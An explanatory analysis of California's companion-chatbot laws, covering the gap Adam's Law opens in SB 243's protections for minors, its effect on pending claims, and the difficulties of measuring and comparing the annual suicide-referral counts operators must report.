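Adam's Law appears to repeal SB 243's rules for minors six months before their replacements begin. The new sections on risk assessments, default settings, harmful replies, crisis steps, advertising and data become operative on 1 July 2027. The amendment deleting section 22602(c) sets no operative date. Ordinary California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after they are signed unless they set another date, so the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027.

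| Rule | Until 31 December 2026 | January to June 2027 | From 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a minor that the chatbot is AI | Required for known minors | Required only if a reasonable person would be misled | Required, with repeats in long sessions |
| Breaks | Reminder every three hours for known minors | None | Usage reminders and default time limits |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct urging, for known minors | None in either law | Reasonable measures against obscene matter, sexual abuse material and simulated romance |
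| Suicide and self-harm | Protocol for all users | The same protocol | The same protocol, with extra steps for children |
| Age | No duty to determine it | Determine age or apply child protections to everyone | The same |

During the gap, neither law would require a companion app that knows a user is 14 to send break reminders or take measures against sexually explicit images. Other laws would still apply, including negligence law and criminal laws on child sexual abuse material.

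The age rule that starts in January may have little effect by itself. An operator can avoid determining ages by giving all users the child protections in the new sections, but those sections do not become operative until July. A company could argue that until then, "the protections afforded to children" under them amount to nothing. A prosecutor could answer that a company choosing this option must apply the protections early. The text does not clearly resolve this disagreement.

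No official or legal expert appears to have commented publicly on the gap. The final Senate analysis, in the record published by CalMatters (2026), says only that the Assembly's amendments "strike overlapping provisions from existing law". Eichen and Leong give both dates and say that Adam's Law repeals the old rules, but do not discuss the months between them.

The bill's history suggests a drafting mistake. Legislators added the deletion two weeks before the final vote, after TechNet complained about having two sets of rules, but the two sets don't overlap until the new rules start. A plaintiff could therefore ask a court to delay the deletion until July. That argument would be hard to win, because the legislature wrote a later date into several other sections and courts are reluctant to add one that it left out.

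The legislature could fix the problem by restoring section 22602(c) until 1 July. It would need an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but requires a two-thirds vote in each house. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, long after the gap had ended. Given the votes for Adam's Law, the two-thirds requirement should be less of an obstacle than the limited time.

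The practical effect will depend on the company. Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta had already adopted limits for teenagers that went beyond SB 243, and they have little reason to remove them for six months. The risk is greater on small apps that did only what the law required.

### Claims over breaches in 2026

The deletion may also affect people whom a company harmed while section 22602(c) was in force. Adam's Law has no saving clause, a provision that preserves existing claims after a repeal. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), the California Supreme Court restated the general rule that repealing a statute without such a clause ends pending cases that depend entirely on it, unless the plaintiff's rights have already vested. A right that exists only because of a statute usually does not vest until final judgment.

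An operator could therefore argue that, from 1 January 2027, nobody can recover under SB 243 for a missing break reminder or an explicit image in 2026, even if they had already sued.

Plaintiffs can point out that the legislature left SB 243's right to sue in place, so a court might decide that the deletion ends the duties only for the future. Courts also sometimes treat an old rule as continuing when the legislature replaces it with a substantially similar one, but the six-month gap and the differences between the old and new rules weaken that argument. Adam's Law states that its new chapter does not relieve operators of duties under other laws, but the deletion is outside that chapter.

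The operator's argument seems stronger, though no court appears to have considered it for SB 243. The PolyBuzz lawsuit, which a California mother filed in December 2026, could be an early test if it relies on the rule about sexual content for known minors. If that claim failed, she would still have her negligence and product liability claims. The argument is less of a threat to the suit against Google over a 13-year-old's suicide plans, because that suit's SB 243 claim can rely on the suicide protocol, which Adam's Law leaves in force.

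## The annual reports due from July 2027

Section 22603 of SB 243, which Adam's Law leaves unchanged, requires operators to send the Office of Suicide Prevention a report every year.

### What an operator must report

The text enacted by the California Legislature lists three items:

- the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year
- its protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal thoughts among users
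- its protocols to prohibit a chatbot response "about suicidal ideation or actions with the user"

The third item literally describes protocols that stop a chatbot from discussing suicide at all. Legislators presumably meant protocols that stop harmful responses, since suicide prevention training tells people to ask about suicide directly. The item only requires operators to report their protocols, so it does not itself ban discussion of suicide.

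The report may include "only" these items and may not include personal information about users. This protects privacy, but it also prevents an operator from adding its number of users or its error rate, which it could still publish elsewhere.

The Office must post "data from" the reports on its website. The law sets no deadline for this and does not specify whether the Office must name each operator or post the protocols along with the counts.

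It is also unclear what counts as one referral. If a chatbot shows a banner with a hotline number and repeats the number in its reply, that could be one referral or two. Nepal and colleagues found that some chatbots repeat their advice after each refusal and others do not, so a conversation with ten refusals could add one referral to one operator's total and about eleven to another's. Section 22603 also does not limit the count to users in California, so one company might report a worldwide total and another a state total.

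### The first report covers 2026

A report filed in 2027 must include the number of referrals from the preceding calendar year, 2026. Operators therefore needed to start counting on the day SB 243 took effect, 80 days after Newsom signed it.

Section 22603 does not expressly require operators to keep records during 2026. An operator that did not count its referrals that year could search its saved conversations for them. Running its current detection software on those conversations would be less reliable, because the result would be the number of referrals the software would make now rather than the number the operator sent. If the operator had deleted the conversations to protect users' privacy, it might be unable to recover the number.

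The due date is also vague. The duty to report annually begins on 1 July 2027, which most naturally means that the first report is due on that day or soon after. But an operator that waited until early 2028 would report on 2027, and the state might never receive the figures for 2026. The Office could prevent this by announcing a deadline.

### Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts

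Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law does not specify any. Clinicians and researchers have well-tested instruments for this, and *A Review of Suicide Risk Assessment Tools and Their Measured Psychometric Properties* identifies the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and Beck's Scale for Suicide Ideation as the two most commonly used.

#### How the Columbia scale works

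Three American universities developed the Columbia scale for a 2007 study of adolescents with depression. In 2012 the Food and Drug Administration declared it the standard for measuring suicidal thoughts and behaviour in clinical trials, according to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*.

The short version has two to six questions. In the Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Columbia Suicide Severity Risk Scale* (2025), the first asks whether the person has wished in the past month to be dead or to go to sleep and not wake up, and the second asks whether they have actually had thoughts of killing themselves. Anyone who answers no to the second question skips to the last one, while anyone who answers yes first gets questions three to five, starting with whether they have thought about how they might do it. The county rates a yes to either of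 the first two questions as low risk, and a yes to the third as moderate.

The full scale grades suicidal thoughts from 1, a wish to be dead, to 5, a plan and an intention to act. According to *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness*, the scale also rates the intensity of these thoughts, including how often they occur, how long they last and how well the person can control them.

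#### Why it does not transfer easily to chats

Anyone can use the Columbia scale without mental health training, and the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *FAQ* lists teachers, clergy and high school students among the scale's users. The obstacle is that the scale records a person's answers to set questions, while detection software has to work with whatever the user writes.

A person who answers no on the scale has denied having suicidal thoughts, but a chatbot user who never mentions suicide may still have them. The short form also covers the past month, while a chat message may refer to last night, to ten years ago or to a character in a story. The research behind the scale therefore does not show that software can correctly predict how a user would have answered.

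Even the questionnaire is often wrong when clinicians use it to predict behaviour. The review of assessment tools reports that the Korean version identified 58.6% of people who attempted suicide and correctly classified 79.6% of those who did not. SB 243 requires operators only to measure suicidal thoughts, which is easier than predicting behaviour.

A chatbot could ask the Columbia questions itself. This would be closer to the tested method, but users may answer software differently, and the operator would need a plan for those who answered yes. Some legislators doubted that chatbots should do this, and the findings in a 2026 bill, published in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), describe companion chatbots as unsuitable for assessing risk.

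Using the scale to test the software is more practical. Nepal and colleagues adapted its levels into messages for chatbots, from "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up" at level 1 to a statement of readiness to act at level 4 or 5. An operator could run many of these messages through its detection system and record the share it catches at each level. The results would be evidence of how well the system works, though invented messages are usually clearer than real ones.

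#### How well people and software agree

Any test of detection software needs a set of messages that people have labelled correctly. Psychiatrists can agree closely if they share written rules. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently sorted 20 posts into four levels of severity, and no two differed by more than one level on any post. But 20 posts is a small sample, and a single psychiatrist labelled the other 496 in the collection.

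*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tested guardrails for mental health chatbots, using 94 messages to score crisis detection. Of these, 18 messages described a crisis under the main labels, and 26 did under a second rater's alternative labels. A company could therefore change its measured error rate substantially by choosing a different expert to label the messages.

Software has similar trouble. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested 17 AI models on grading suicide risk in Chinese group chats. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers read them all and confirmed 69, or 85%. That is a good result, but the share would probably be lower on an ordinary service, where fewer users are in distress.

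Missed cases are harder to measure because someone has to read conversations that the software did not flag. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, had clinicians read a random sample of 600 without knowing how the software had classified them. The study used a statistical rule under which finding no failures in 600 conversations rules out a failure rate above about 0.5%. A general-purpose assistant would need a much larger sample. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so 600 random messages would probably contain none.

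### The Office's role and costs

The Office of Suicide Prevention is part of the California Department of Public Health. A 2020 law authorised it, and it opened in July 2021, according to the department's *Office of Suicide Prevention Annual Highlights Brief* (2025). Its work includes advising local suicide prevention programmes and publishing data. It is not a technology regulator, and section 22603 gives it no power to inspect an operator's records.

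As of early December 2026, the Office is not known to have issued a reporting form, a definition of a referral or a list of acceptable methods. The California Department of Public Health's only known statement about the data is in *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025). The Department said it would review operators' data "for further policy recommendations" and use them to track what suicide prevention guidance chatbots give and how often.

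California gave more direction in an earlier law on suicide screening in hospitals. The California Department of Public Health's *AFL 23-02* explains that the law suggested as a model the tools recommended by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The Office could publish similar advice for chatbots, but it would first have to decide which methods have enough evidence behind them. Hanson expects operators to struggle to report accurately because language models still miss passive or ambiguous suicidal thoughts.

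The Legislature's two fiscal committees estimated the cost differently. The Senate's committee warned of "unknown, potentially significant" work for the Department, according to the California Legislature's September 2025 analysis. The Assembly's committee called the costs "minor and absorbable" because the Department had said its existing staff could handle the work (Assembly Appropriations analysis, August 2025). The Department's view is plausible if staff only collect the reports and post the numbers, but checking whether the numbers were accurate or comparable would take more time and different skills.

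The Office may not be permanent either. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988* (2026) notes that state law allows, but does not require, the Department to have such an office. The Department could close the Office or merge it with another, and section 22603 does not specify who would then receive the reports.

### Why the counts will be hard to compare

In this invented example, two operators have users with the same risk. Each user sends 100 messages a year, and 0.05% of messages express suicidal thoughts. The cautious operator has 100,000 users and sets a low detection threshold, so its software detects 98% of suicidal messages but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The less cautious operator has a million users and sets a high threshold, so its software detects 70% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Each flagged message produces one referral.

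| | Cautious operator | Less cautious operator |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Messages in the year | 10 million | 100 million |
| Suicidal messages | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Suicidal messages that received a referral | 4,900 | 35,000 |
| Suicidal messages missed | 100 | 15,000 |
| False alarms | 499,750 | 99,950 |
| **Referrals reported to the state** | **504,650** | **134,950** |

The state would receive only the last row. It shows the cautious operator making almost four times as many referrals with a tenth of the users, which could easily look like evidence of a more dangerous product. If journalists or legislators read the counts that way, operators would have a reason to raise their thresholds, which would cause them to miss more suicidal messages.

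Treating a high count as good would not solve the problem, because almost all of the cautious operator's referrals are false alarms. A low count could mean that users are safe, that the software misses suicidal messages, or that the chatbot detects distress but fails to refer the user. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that this last failure is frequent.

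#### The figures that are missing

Publishing the number of users would make the comparison worse, because the cautious operator would report about 5,047 referrals per 1,000 users and the other 135. Publishing the number of conversations or messages would show how heavily people use each service, but here it would leave the same gap.

False alarms matter much more. Without them, the cautious operator would have 49 correct referrals per 1,000 users and the other would have 35. Adding the messages each operator missed brings both to 50, which shows that their users have the same risk. Operators would have to estimate both kinds of error by having trained people review samples of flagged and unflagged messages.

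A count of the people who received referrals would also help, because one user in a long crisis might trigger dozens of referrals. Data on outcomes, such as how many people contacted a crisis service, would show whether the referrals had any effect.

Changes in detection can also make counts hard to compare from year to year. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says it is tuning its detection thresholds because some harmful content had got through. Such a change could raise an operator's count even if its users were no more distressed than the year before. Each report would need to give the dates of these changes, or readers could mistake their effects for a trend in users' mental health.

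### What supporters hope to learn

The state's psychiatric association argued that annual data would help policymakers and clinicians understand how chatbots affect young people's mental health. Padilla's office also said in a California Senate press release that the reports would help give "a more complete picture" of the effects on users.

Referral counts do not measure whether a chatbot made anyone more or less suicidal. They also will not separate minors from adults, so they cannot be used to track young people in particular.

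The reports could still serve more modest purposes. The Office could see which companies reported nothing, although it has no official list of operators to check against. If a popular app reported only a few dozen referrals in a year, that would be a reason to ask whether its protocol works. If the Office posts the protocols too, researchers could compare them in one place, including those of small companies that attract little scrutiny.

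The Office could improve the data without a new law by defining a referral and asking every operator to count the same users. It could also ask each operator to include thresholds and test results when describing how it detects suicidal thoughts. A company might object that the law requires it to report its protocols but not measurements of how well they work, so an amendment would be safer. The independent audits under Adam's Law may fill part of the gap for children, but the first are not due until 2029.

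From 2028, AB 1988 would also have required operators to report to the Office every serious crisis message they detected, each pause they imposed on a conversation and what they did next. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026) estimated "negligible" costs for the Department even with this extra material. The bill would have made it easier to see what happened after a detection, but it did not require operators to report false alarms or missed cases. It passed the Assembly and then stalled in the Senate, where the last recorded action is a hearing cancelled at its author's request on 26 June 2026.
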